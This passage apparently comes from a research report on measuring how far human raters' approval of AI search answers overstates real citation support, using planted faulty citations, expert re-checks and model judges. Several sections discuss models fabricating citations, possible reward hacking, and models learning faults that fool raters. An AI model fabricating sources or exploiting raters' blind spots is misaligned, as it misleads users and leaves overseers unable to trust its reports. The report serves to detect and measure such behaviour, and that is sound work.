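Even if the features were uncorrelated, this method would need votes on about 2,600 answer pairs at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting the complete loss of a weight as large as SciArena's 0.155 per standard deviation. With six citations per answer, roughly the average in Search Arena, each checkpoint would have about 31,000 citations. Labeling them at two minutes each would take experts over 1,000 hours, so in practice a model would have to supply most of the labels and experts would check a sample.

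## Planting unsupported citations to measure what raters catch

Expert labelling is slow because experts first have to find the bad citations. Planting avoids this search because researchers create the bad citations themselves. They take answers that are supported by the cited sources, alter some so that the sources no longer support them, and mix these plants into the raters' ordinary work. The share of plants that raters approve is an estimate of the false positive rate, *f*.

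### Building and hiding the plants

The test starts with answers that experts have read against the full sources and found supported. In an invented example, an answer states that a drug shortened hospital stays by two days in a trial of 400 adults and quotes the trial report. The table shows three ways to change the example so that the citation no longer supports the claim.

| Alteration | Altered answer | What a rater must do to notice |
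|---|---|---|
| Swap the source | Cites another trial of the drug, which did not record length of stay | Read the cited report |
| Alter the quotation | Changes "two days" to "four days" in both claim and quotation | Compare the quotation with the report |
| Strengthen the claim | States that the drug shortens stays in adults and children | Compare the claim with the quotation |

The alterations should be ones the system could produce itself. GopherCite's software allowed only exact quotations, so an altered quotation would test its raters on an error they would never otherwise see.

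An expert who did not make the change then reads the altered answer and its source to confirm that the source does not support the claim. A swapped source sometimes does support it, and without this check the study would mark raters wrong for correctly approving the answer.

Editing can leave traces that reveal which citations were planted. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors at OpenAI insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The team then trained models to tell edited code from untouched code, and small models struggled. Researchers who plant citations can also make harmless edits to some supported answers, so that signs of editing no longer indicate a fault.

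The supported answers serve as controls. Raters see plants and controls in random order, with their usual limits on time and access, and aren't told which is which. No rater sees two versions of the same answer. Verdicts on plants stay out of the reward model's training data.

A rejected plant counts as a catch and a rejected control as a false alarm. If raters reject 40% of plants and 15% of controls, *f* is 0.60 and the true positive rate, *t*, is 0.85. Some of the catches are luck, because the rater would have rejected the answer anyway. If raters reject plants for unrelated reasons as often as they reject controls, the share of faults they really notice, *n*, satisfies

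0.40 = n + (1 − n)·0.15

which gives about 0.29. A more direct check is to ask raters for their reasons and see whether these name the planted fault.

### Random citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a simple version of the source swap in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They recruited 303 people, who each asked ten questions of their own on a website. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and the site attached zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random pages taken from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address.

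On a scale from 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression, citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13 over no citations.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. The net gain alone is weak evidence for this, because its standard error is roughly 0.1. The regression also treats all ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the real uncertainty is larger.

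The participants' behavior supports the conclusion better. They moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. In the other 90%, a random citation looked the same to them as a relevant one, so if the bracketed number increased their trust, it did so for both.

That makes the 0.27-point penalty for random citations hard to explain. If the penalty came only from the tenth of answers that participants checked, those answers would have had to lose about 2.7 points on average. But checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55, and participants did not become less trusting on later questions after checking a random citation. Chance differences between the two groups of about 100 people probably account for part of the penalty.

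Participants also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. But they chose which citations to check, and people who already doubt an answer have more reason to look at its sources. To measure how checking affects ratings, researchers would have to require it for a random half of the answers. Even then, participants would learn much less from seeing a web address than from reading the page.

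The experiment cannot provide *t* and *f* because participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale and did not judge whether the citations supported the answer. The relevant citations also came from a Google search run on the finished answer, and nobody confirmed that they supported it.

### People whose task is to find faults

Ding and colleagues' participants had no instructions to check anything. In other experiments people were looking for faults and still missed most of them.

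In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), paid labelers summarized one aspect of a text and then wrote a second summary with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Other labelers listed everything wrong with the misleading summaries, with no time limit. They named the intended flaw 27% of the time, or 45% when they also saw critiques written by a model (each figure has a standard error of five points). These labelers were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, which may have led them to miss some flaws.

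Professional reviewers did about as well in an experiment that Schroter and colleagues published in 2008. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says that 607 reviewers for a medical journal received three published trial reports with nine major errors added to each. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors, depending on the paper, or about 29% to 33%.

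McAleese and colleagues' contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did. The researchers attribute this first to the contractors' short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs.

None of these catch rates converts directly into *f*. A peer reviewer who finds three errors out of nine may still reject the paper, while a citation rater who misses the only fault in an answer will probably approve it. If a rater notices each fault independently with a probability of 0.29, they have a 64% chance of noticing at least one of three. Plants with several faults would therefore make raters look much more careful than they are with answers that contain only one.

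### How many plants to use

With 100 planted citations, the standard error on an *f* of 0.60 is about five percentage points, and using 400 halves it. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 between two checkpoints requires about 350 planted citations at each.

Adding plants also changes the share of faulty answers that raters see, and people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a threat from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that false alarms fall along with catches, because people become more reluctant to report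 a threat. This is a change in criterion rather than in *d′*.

However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was fairly easy. All of this evidence comes from tasks where people search within images, so it may not apply to checking a claim against its source.

If the effect does carry over, adding many plants will make raters look better at catching unsupported citations than they are. If 10% of ordinary answers are unsupported, adding 100 plants to 1,000 answers raises the faulty share to 18%, while adding them to 10,000 keeps it below 11%. Developers who already collect thousands of ratings can use the larger pool.

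Successful training could also raise *f* by making bad citations rarer. During DR Tulu's reinforcement learning, bad citations fell from about a third of the total to a tenth. Human raters following that run might have become less watchful because they saw fewer bad citations, even if none had become more convincing. Researchers can test for this by showing raters answers from checkpoints before and after the drop, in separate sessions with the same share of faulty answers. To correct approval, though, they need *f* measured at the share of faults that raters ordinarily see.

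Raters should not learn which planted citations they missed until the measurement is over. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Feedback on planted citations could therefore change both the detection rate and the false alarm rate while researchers are trying to measure them.

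### Planted errors and AI reviewers

Recent tests of AI reviewers show which planted errors a model catches when it takes the rater's place. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. They used one clean copy and three altered copies of each paper, and each altered copy had at most one error of each of four types. The citation errors ranged from slightly misquoting a value to reversing the cited paper's conclusion.

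In astrophysics, the team's own reviewer, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors. No other system caught more than 26.7%. One of the others, the coding agent Claude Code, was allowed to download the cited papers but never did. Most of Ding and colleagues' participants likewise never looked at a citation.

Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, where it caught 53.3% and three other systems caught between 57.8% and 60.0%. The models seemed to know that literature better, and general knowledge of the field was enough to catch 14 of the 45 planted citation errors there, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. A planted error about a famous result may therefore test the rater's memory rather than whether they consult the source.

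For most of the systems, under 10% of comments on clean copies were judged false. But a panel of models made most of these judgments and also decided which errors each review had caught. People checked the caught errors for only one paper.

The difficulty of the planted errors affects the results as much as the reviewer's ability does. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the first set of planted errors was too basic to distinguish the models. The final set had 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some made by deleting text. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

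The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one case, the missing text included a statement that the paper reported all its measures and exclusions. An equivalent planted error for a citation system is an answer that omits a qualification in its source, such as that a treatment worked only in patients under 50. Every remaining word can be accurate, so nothing in the answer looks wrong.

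Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the more successful systems generally made more comments. One version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors with 704 comments. A reviewer that objects to everything would catch every planted error, so a catch rate has to be read alongside results on controls.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had models insert errors that invalidate a paper's main claims, then filtered out the trivial errors. GPT-5, the best of five models, located 39.1% of the errors within its ten highest-ranked guesses. The difference between this result and Litvak's 71% does not show progress from one model to another, because the plants and the scoring both differed. Similarly, a developer who uses easier plants at a later checkpoint could mistake a higher catch rate for better raters.

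### Correcting approval for raters' errors

Developers can now run the approval formula backwards, with *t* from the controls and *f* from the plants. If raters approve 70% of ordinary answers, 85% of controls and 60% of plants, then

s = (A − f)/(t − f) = (0.70 − 0.60)/(0.85 − 0.60) = 0.40

Raters approve 70% of the answers, but only 40% are supported. If the model's real faults fool raters at a rate of 0.65, slightly more often than the planted ones do, the estimate falls to 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. A 5-point error in *f* therefore produces a 15-point error in estimated support.

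The estimate is this sensitive because the raters approve supported and unsupported answers at similar rates, which makes the denominator small. If they approved 95% of supported answers and 10% of plants, the same 5-point error would move an estimate of 0.40 by less than four points. In the original example, an *f* above 0.70 would make the estimated support negative, which would mean at least one of the rates does not apply to the ordinary answers.

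Controls can also mislead. Experts may choose clear-cut cases because they are quicker to verify, and raters will approve these more readily than typical supported answers. If the true *t* is 0.80, support is 0.50 rather than 0.40.

Sampling error adds to these problems. With 100 plants, 100 controls and 1,000 ordinary answers, the estimate of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.14. If experts labelled just 100 ordinary answers, the standard error would be about 0.05. Planting is therefore a poor way to estimate overall support when raters are this unreliable, even if every plant is realistic. It is more useful for showing which kinds of fault raters miss.

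### Are plants easier than the faults that training selects?

Planted citations may be easier to catch than the unsupported citations a model learns to produce, because researchers choose the planted ones, while training favors whatever faults raters reward. If so, a correction based on how often raters catch the planted citations will overstate support.

In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) measured both planted errors and a system's own errors. The system answers questions by querying a database, and it uses a score to decide whether to show the answer, show it with a warning or withhold it. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. Fixed rules could catch four kinds, such as a query to a table that does not exist, and the system withheld all of those answers. The table shows the other four kinds,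 which a model judge had to catch, followed by the system's own wrong answers.

| | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong time window | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| Planted: wrong calculation, such as a sum for an average | 75.0% | 38.3% |
| Planted: answers a different question | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| Planted: answers only part of the question | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| Real errors | 43.7% | 35.7% |

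For the planted errors, the second column shows the same answers before they were altered. Planting an error raised the share of answers withheld by 37 to 48 points. Real wrong answers were withheld only 8 points more often than correct ones, so the score hardly distinguished the two.

The correction can be far off, as these figures show. The system answered 72.9% of the questions correctly and, by calculation, showed about 62% of its answers. With *t* at 0.643 and *f* anywhere between 0.10 and 0.30, as the judge-based plants suggest, the formula puts the share of correct answers at 94% to 96%.

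A model assigned the correctness labels, and a second round of labelling raised the share of correct answers to 82.6%, still far below the estimate. The real errors were harder to catch even though nobody had trained the answering model against this score, which would have created pressure to evade it. Such training would probably widen the difference.

Plants can also be harder to catch than real faults. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble with inserted bugs than with natural ones. But their contractors were supposed to keep only bugs that a model critic missed at least once in three tries, and a rater had already caught the natural bugs in the comparison. If *f* were 0.60 for such plants and 0.50 for the real faults in the earlier example, the correction would put the supported share at 0.40 when the true share is 0.57.

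The faults that matter most are those that raters have already approved. OpenAI collected training answers that one rater had called flawless and, where a model found a problem, showed its critique to another rater, who lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second rater saw answers rated flawless without a critique, the rating fell substantially only 6% of the time. The two groups of answers differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a fault one rater misses is one another rater will often miss too.

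Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) found in *To Err Is Human* that their AI checker caught 60% of 90 planted errors. The checker also flagged 316 possible errors in published papers, and reviewers on the team confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). Nobody knows how many errors the checker missed in those papers, so the share of real errors it caught can't be calculated.

### Copying plants from recent checkpoints

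It is better to base the planted errors on ones the model already makes. Experts read a random sample of answers from a recent checkpoint, along with their sources, and record how each unsupported answer goes wrong. For example, they might note that an answer claims a cause where the quotation reports a correlation. Researchers then introduce the same fault into supported answers to other questions, keeping the model's current length, tone and number of citations.

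The sample must include faults that raters rejected as well as those they approved. Copying only approved faults would select the ones that are hardest to catch and push *f* too high. The mix of faults should also match the mix in the model's own errors. The rates in the table below are invented.

| Kind of fault | Share of the model's faults | Approved by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | 10% | 25% |
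| Altered quotation | 20% | 50% |
| Overstated claim | 70% | 75% |

With equal numbers of each kind, *f* would be 0.50. Weighting each kind by how common it is raises *f* to 0.65. If approval is again 0.70 and *t* is 0.85, the estimate of support drops from 0.57 to 0.25, although the raters and the plants are the same.

Some of the old plants should stay in use when new ones are added. Raters at the end of training might approve 40% of the first checkpoint's plants, as they did at the start, but 60% of those copied from the latest checkpoint. If the two sets cover comparable questions, the raters have kept their standards and the model's faults have become harder to see. If approval of the old plants had also risen to 60%, the raters would have changed.

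The copies also need testing. Raters can judge them alongside the original faulty answers from the checkpoint, and if they approve 65% of the originals and 60% of the copies, the copies are five percentage points too easy to catch. Even a close match leaves out any fault the experts missed. Litvak considers correcting for this by counting rarely caught errors more heavily, so that a kind of error with a 10% catch rate would count ten times, but no weight can recover a kind of error that nobody ever catches.

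## Experts re-checking cited sources

Planted citations can only contain faults that someone thought of. To find the faults a model actually makes, experts have to check each claim in its ordinary answers against the cited sources. Their judgments are the gold labels for measuring the gap between rater approval and verified support, so the measured gap depends on how they split an answer into claims, how much of each source they read and how they count partial support.

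### From an answer to a score

The expert first splits the answer into claims. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) treated each sentence as one claim. They left out only sentences that assert nothing about the outside world, such as a question to the user. They kept obvious statements, because what one reader finds obvious may be new to another. A sentence like "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" makes two claims, so later audits often split answers into units smaller than a sentence.

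The expert then opens each cited source and looks for the relevant passage. The expert counts the claim as supported if a reader could fairly say "According to the cited pages, [claim]", given the question and the rest of the answer. Liu and colleagues' annotators also copied out the fewest sentences that justified their verdict, so that a second person can check it quickly.

Next comes the label. Take the earlier claim that a drug shortened hospital stays by two days in a trial of 400 adults.

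| Label | What the cited source contains |
|---|---|
| Full support | The two-day difference and the 400 adults |
| Partial support | The two-day difference, but not the size of the trial |
| No support | Only a list of the drug's side effects |
| Contradicted | A finding that the drug made no difference to length of stay |

Liu and colleagues had no separate label for contradiction and counted it as partial or no support. A separate label is more useful to a developer, because citing a source that contradicts the claim does more harm than citing an irrelevant one.

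At least two experts should label some of the same claims without seeing each other's verdicts. They can settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third expert to decide. Dropping the disputed claims takes less work, but it removes the hard cases, which raters are also likely to get wrong.

Finally, the labels become two scores, the same two that DR Tulu's developers reported:

citation recall = fully supported claims / claims that need support

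citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

A citation counts towards precision if it fully supports its claim. It also counts if it supports part of the claim, as long as no single citation supports the whole claim but the citations together do. For the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels", one page might support the point about cardiovascular health and another the point about cholesterol, and both citations would count.

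An answer might have four sentences: one with a citation that fully supports it, one with two citations that each support half, one with an irrelevant citation and one with no citation. Recall, the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, is 2/4, or 50%. Precision, the share of citations that support their sentence at least in part, is 3/4, or 75%. Auditors need both because a system could raise its recall by citing every page it found, or its precision by citing only when support is clear. They often combine the two as F₁, the harmonic mean, which is 0.60 here.

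These scores are for individual claims and citations, not the whole answers over which the approval-support gap is measured. If an answer counts as supported only when all its claims are, an answer with ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of support, has only about a 60% chance of being supported. A developer who compares approval of whole answers with support for single claims will therefore underestimate the gap.

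### Helpfulness and precision in four search engines

Liu and colleagues' audit is dated, since it covered answers collected in February and March 2023, but it remains a clear example of the method. They sent 1,450 questions to four search engines that wrote answers with citations. The 34 annotators were crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, not experts, and they spent about four minutes on each answer with citations. They rated how helpful the answer seemed before they judged its citations, so the same people gave both a rating close to approval and a judgment of support.

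| | Perceived utility (1 to 5) | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7 | 89.5 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6 | 72.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1 | 63.6 |

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Yet the average utility rating was 4.50 out of 5. YouChat had the highest rating, although its citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine.

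Utility and precision had a correlation of −0.96 across the averages of four systems. If the two were unrelated, four systems would still produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The correlation also doesn't show that any one system's more helpful-looking answers have worse citations. The correlation between utility and recall, calculated from the same table, was weaker, at −0.53.

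Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest to the wording of its sources. Copied text nearly always has support, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which were well cited but unhelpful.

If rater approval rises while citation precision falls during training, the model may have learned to deceive raters. It may instead have stopped copying irrelevant passages and started writing its own answers, which contain more mistakes. Experts can tell these cases apart by also recording whether each supported claim helps answer the question.

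Average recall also varied by type of question, from 63.4% for factual questions with short answers to 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. This is another reason to use the same questions at every checkpoint.

### How much of the source the checker reads

In more recent audits, a model usually does the labelling and people check a sample. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in medicine. A model wrote 222 clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Fourteen models then answered the questions, with a word-for-word quotation after each claim. Software checked the quotations against the guidelines, allowing for small differences in formatting, and a DeepSeek model judged whether they supported the claims.

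The table gives the results for four of the models, as percentages of each model's claims.

| | Has a verbatim quotation | At least partly supported by it | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

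Most shortfalls came from a detail missing from the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but didn't mention the 12 weeks. Less often, a model turned a weak recommendation into a strong one or extended it to patients the guideline didn't cover.

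For the last column, the DeepSeek model searched all the guideline sections that the answering model had read for the missing evidence. This more than doubled the share of fully supported claims for Claude Opus 5. Most of what Claude Opus 5 had written was in its sources, but it had quoted too little of them.

An expert who sees only the quotation would put Claude Opus 5's support near 37%, while one who can use everything the model read would put it near 85%. An expert who opens only the cited section would probably give a figure in between. If a developer gave experts the quotation at one checkpoint and the full source at the next, measured support could rise a lot even if the model hadn't changed.

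The choice of measure also affects what training can improve. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to quote evidence for every point in a claim, support improved for most models. During training, the same change would raise the strict measure of support but might barely change the generous one. Both measures are worth having, since a busy doctor who reads only the quotation benefits from the change.

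Two members of Zhang's team labelled 70 of the cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.85 between the two people, and 0.86 and 0.81 between each of them and the judge. These are good figures for a small sample, but the check covered only the judgment of quotations. The generous figures in the last column depend on a separate search by the same model, which it did not cover.

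### Real sources that do not support the claim

Checking that cited documents exist can miss most bad citations. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had three models research unsolved biomedical questions using ten databases. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations did not lead to a real document. But a model that judged the 4,649 real citations rated 15.9% as not supporting their claim, and a model from another developer put the share at 10.6%.

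In one case, a model wrote that an mRNA vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, which is roughly correct. But the article number it cited belongs to a study of eyes that never mentions a vaccine. Readers may trust a working link more than a dead one, although Jeong treats this as a hypothesis.

Models made all the judgments behind these rates. They read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support in the body of an article, but judging 149 citations from the full text gave a similar rate of 16.1%. People without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the models did, and their agreement with the models was weak to moderate (kappas of 0.29 and 0.51). Jeong has not yet compared the rates with expert labels.

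Model-written reference answers cannot replace those labels. For each question, Jeong had a model write a reference answer to help draft the marking criteria. Nearly all the citations in these answers were real, but in a sample of about 360, a model judged that about 74% did not support the claims they were attached to. Jeong therefore did not use the answers as an answer key. A developer who used them that way would reward other models for repeating the same errors.

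Correct answers can also have poor citations. In *L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2026), two systems each answered 90% of 50 recent legal questions correctly. The system that searched before writing from the results had a citation F₁ of 0.75, while GPT-5.4-mini with built-in web search had 0.22. If a training run had moved a model from one behavior to the other, someone measuring only correctness would not have noticed the change.

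These labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and should be treated with more caution than the clinical ones. When a person labelled 65 items from a related audit of bar exam questions without seeing the model's verdicts, agreement fell below the minimum kappa of 0.55 that Yuan and Wang had set in advance. They treat the human labels as a stress test, not as validation.

Auditors also need a rule for sources that won't open. Yuan and Wang count them as failures so that a made-up web address can't improve a system's score, but this also fails real articles behind paywalls. Temporary faults can distort the results more. In Jeong's first check, databases refused some requests because the software had sent too many, and the software recorded those articles as missing. This inflated the count of fabricated citations more than tenfold until Jeong had the software try again. An expert with library access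 could settle many such cases, and the rest are best reported separately.

### A legal tool checked by people with legal training

In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a citation checker with people trained in law. Their system drafts a legal answer, splits its reasoning into assertions and labels each one as supported, partly supported, unsupported or attached to the wrong source. Two research collaborators with legal training labelled 148 assertions without seeing the system's labels. They agreed on 131, and their labels for those became the gold labels.

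Any verdict other than "supported" counts as a warning. The annotators confirmed about 80% of the tool's warnings (precision 0.802), and the tool flagged 87.5% of the assertions that they did not judge "supported" (recall 0.875). These scores rate the tool, unlike citation precision and recall, which rate answers. The tool was much worse at identifying the type of problem, choosing the same one of the four labels as the annotators only 45.8% of the time.

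The recall figure depends heavily on how the team drew the sample. It contained 37 assertions for each of the four verdicts, so three quarters were warnings. The two rates correspond to 77 correct warnings, 19 false ones, 11 missed problems and 24 assertions that the tool rightly passed. This means 11 of the 35 assertions it passed, or 31%, had a problem.

Suppose that in ordinary use the tool passes 80 of every 100 assertions, and that its verdicts are as reliable as in the sample. About 16 of its 20 warnings would be correct, and about 25 of the 80 passed assertions (31%) would have a problem. The tool would catch 16 of the 41 problems, or 39%. This estimate is rough because the 31% comes from only 35 assertions and has a standard error of about eight points. Still, the calculation shows why auditors have to weight such labels by how common each verdict is.

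The test was also limited because the annotators saw only the assertions that the tool had extracted. If an answer made twelve claims and the tool extracted ten, nobody checked the other two. Qian and colleagues therefore call their recall an upper bound in this respect. To find the dropped claims, experts would have to split some of the original answers into claims themselves.

Claims that something is absent from a source are hard for both tools and experts to check. One answer stated that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property and cited a clause on sharing revenue. The tool marked the claim as unsupported, and no single clause could have supported it. An expert has to read the whole contract to verify such a claim.

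### Fabricated citations across the stages of post-training

These audits examined finished systems and did not follow one model through training. Zain Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* compared checkpoints, but it used a model as judge and tested whether cited works exist. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

The main analysis covered three families of open models with four checkpoints each. The first checkpoint is the base model, which has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, preference optimization trains it on choices between answers, and a final stage produces the released model. Each checkpoint answered 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine under four different prompts. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated,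 and an answer without citations counted as honest.

Some questions concerned well-known works, some concerned real but obscure works, and the rest had no correct citation. Among the questions about obscure works, the modelled share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage.

Much of the contrast arises because base models rarely cite anything, so few of their answers could contain a fabricated citation. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one citation, across all questions and prompts.

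| | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 21.3 | 61.5 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 18.7 | 66.6 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 5.3 | 54.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

The odds of a fabricated citation followed a similar pattern. Compared with the base models, they were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after each of the two later stages, so most of the increase came before the models trained on anyone's preferences. The models may have learned from example answers that good answers have citations, without learning how to find real ones.

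Naboulsi expected reward hacking to produce the steepest rise for obscure works, where an honest answer is possible but a fake one may be rewarded. The rise was about as steep for well-known works. With each further stage, the odds grew by a factor 1.09 times as large for obscure works as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). The test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the registered size with twelve checkpoints. Three more checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction.

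Changing the prompt produced the clearest result. Asking for at least two citations raised the modelled rate of fabrication in post-trained models from 34% to 74%, while asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to 45%. A model trained to follow instructions may supply citations because the user asked for them, whether or not it can produce real ones, so reward hacking isn't needed to explain this result either.

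Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It preferred the final model's answers to the base model's in 86% of pairs from a model family excluded from its training data, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. Its preferences therefore depended mostly on the number of citations, as the votes in Search Arena may have. A reward of this kind could encourage fabrication, but the study cannot show that it did so in these models, because nobody varied the reward during their training.

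The study also can't show whether support changed. It had a label for real works cited for claims they don't support, but the judge never used it. A model might learn to stop fabricating citations during training and still cite the eye study for the vaccine claim.

### Validating the judge and watching it drift

Software first looked up every citation in five databases. On 50 citations that Naboulsi had labelled by hand, the lookup alone was right 46% of the time, and adding a model judge with web search raised that to 96%. But 88% of the 50 were real, so marking every citation as real would have been right 88% of the time.

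A second sample of 150 citations contained more fabricated ones and was a harder test. When the sample was weighted to match the full collection, the pipeline's accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for labelling every citation real. The pipeline found 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it labelled fabricated really were.

The worst results came from citations the judge had never seen. The original plan accepted every citation the databases confirmed, but only 12 of the 20 sampled were correctly confirmed. Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 such citations, which raised the rate from 49.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi did all the hand labelling alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

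The judge was also uneven across fields. It could not use the database of court decisions, and it settled nearly half of its legal verdicts after a single lookup, calling 90% of those citations real. After one search, the judge or a hurried expert could confirm that a case with the given name exists but miss that it does not appear in the cited volume and page. The study may therefore have undercounted legal fabrications.

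The judge's behavior changed twice during the work, as mentioned earlier. The log shows how.

| | First 16,500 citations | Next 7,500 | Last 7,980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged without any reported lookup | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Judged real | 46.4% | 37.1% | 43.2% |
| Judged fabricated | 36.9% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Judged unverifiable | 16.7% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

In the middle period, the judge more often gave a verdict without searching. It later resumed searching, but the share of citations it called fabricated stayed high. A developer who monitored only whether the search tool was working would have concluded that the problem was over.

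The drift probably did not cause the rise across training stages, because Naboulsi found no sign that it affected some stages more than others (p = 0.83). But it makes the absolute rates less certain.

Naboulsi had the judge reassess 500 old citations with exactly the same prompts, to separate changes in the judge from changes in the citations. Of the 250 from the first stretch, 29 changed from unverifiable to fabricated and only three changed the other way. The judge had become more likely to label a citation fabricated when it couldn't find the work, while its verdicts of "real" hardly changed.

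Human experts' labeling standards may drift too. Having experts relabel some citations from the first checkpoint with each later batch would reveal this drift, just as reusing old planted items does for raters.

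## Accurate quotations that mislead and counter-evidence left out

An answer can mislead readers even when every quotation in it is accurate. Checking the quoted words against the source misses two faults. In the first, the words are genuine, but the surrounding text in the source gives them a different meaning. In the second, the quotation is fair, but the answer leaves out the other evidence, most of which contradicts it.

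*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) gives a real example of a misleading quotation. Asked about the right to property under India's constitution, a system quoted a web page as saying that it is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The page was a multiple-choice question, and the quoted words were one of the statements students had to judge. When answers consisted of quotations, citations failed to support their claims only when the words were taken out of context.

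Correct figures can mislead when other relevant figures are left out. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes a German newspaper's report on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper reported that half of respondents found ARD's programmes politically balanced and 22% found them left-leaning. It left out the 19% who found them conservative, so readers could not tell that ARD's critics were almost evenly split.

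The software that Zhang and colleagues used to check clinical quotations accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle, and the omitted words could include a qualification. Their model judge, like GopherCite's raters, was not shown any of the text around the quotation.

### One answer, judged with different access

Suppose someone asks whether a drug shortens hospital stays. The system answers yes and quotes a trial report: "Patients given the drug went home two days earlier." The quotation is exact and the trial was sound. Three years after the trial, a review of nine trials, including this one, found no effect. The answer does not mention the review.

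A rater who sees the answer and the quotation approves because they match. A quotation checker passes the quotation because its words appear in the report. An expert who reads the whole report also has no objection, because the trial did find a two-day difference. But an expert with a search tool finds the review and concludes that the answer is misleading.

Now suppose there is no review, but the next sentence of the report says the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how ill the patients were. The rater and the quotation checker still approve the answer, but this time an expert can reject it using only the report.

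In the first version, the citation supports what the answer says about the trial, but not what the reader infers about the drug. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, likewise notes that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. An approval-support gap calculated from ordinary support labels would therefore not count this omission.

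### Three levels of checking

Each level catches faults that the previous one misses, but takes longer. The times in the table are rough assumptions, applied to 300 answers that each address a different question and contain six citations.

| Level | Work | Assumed time | Total |
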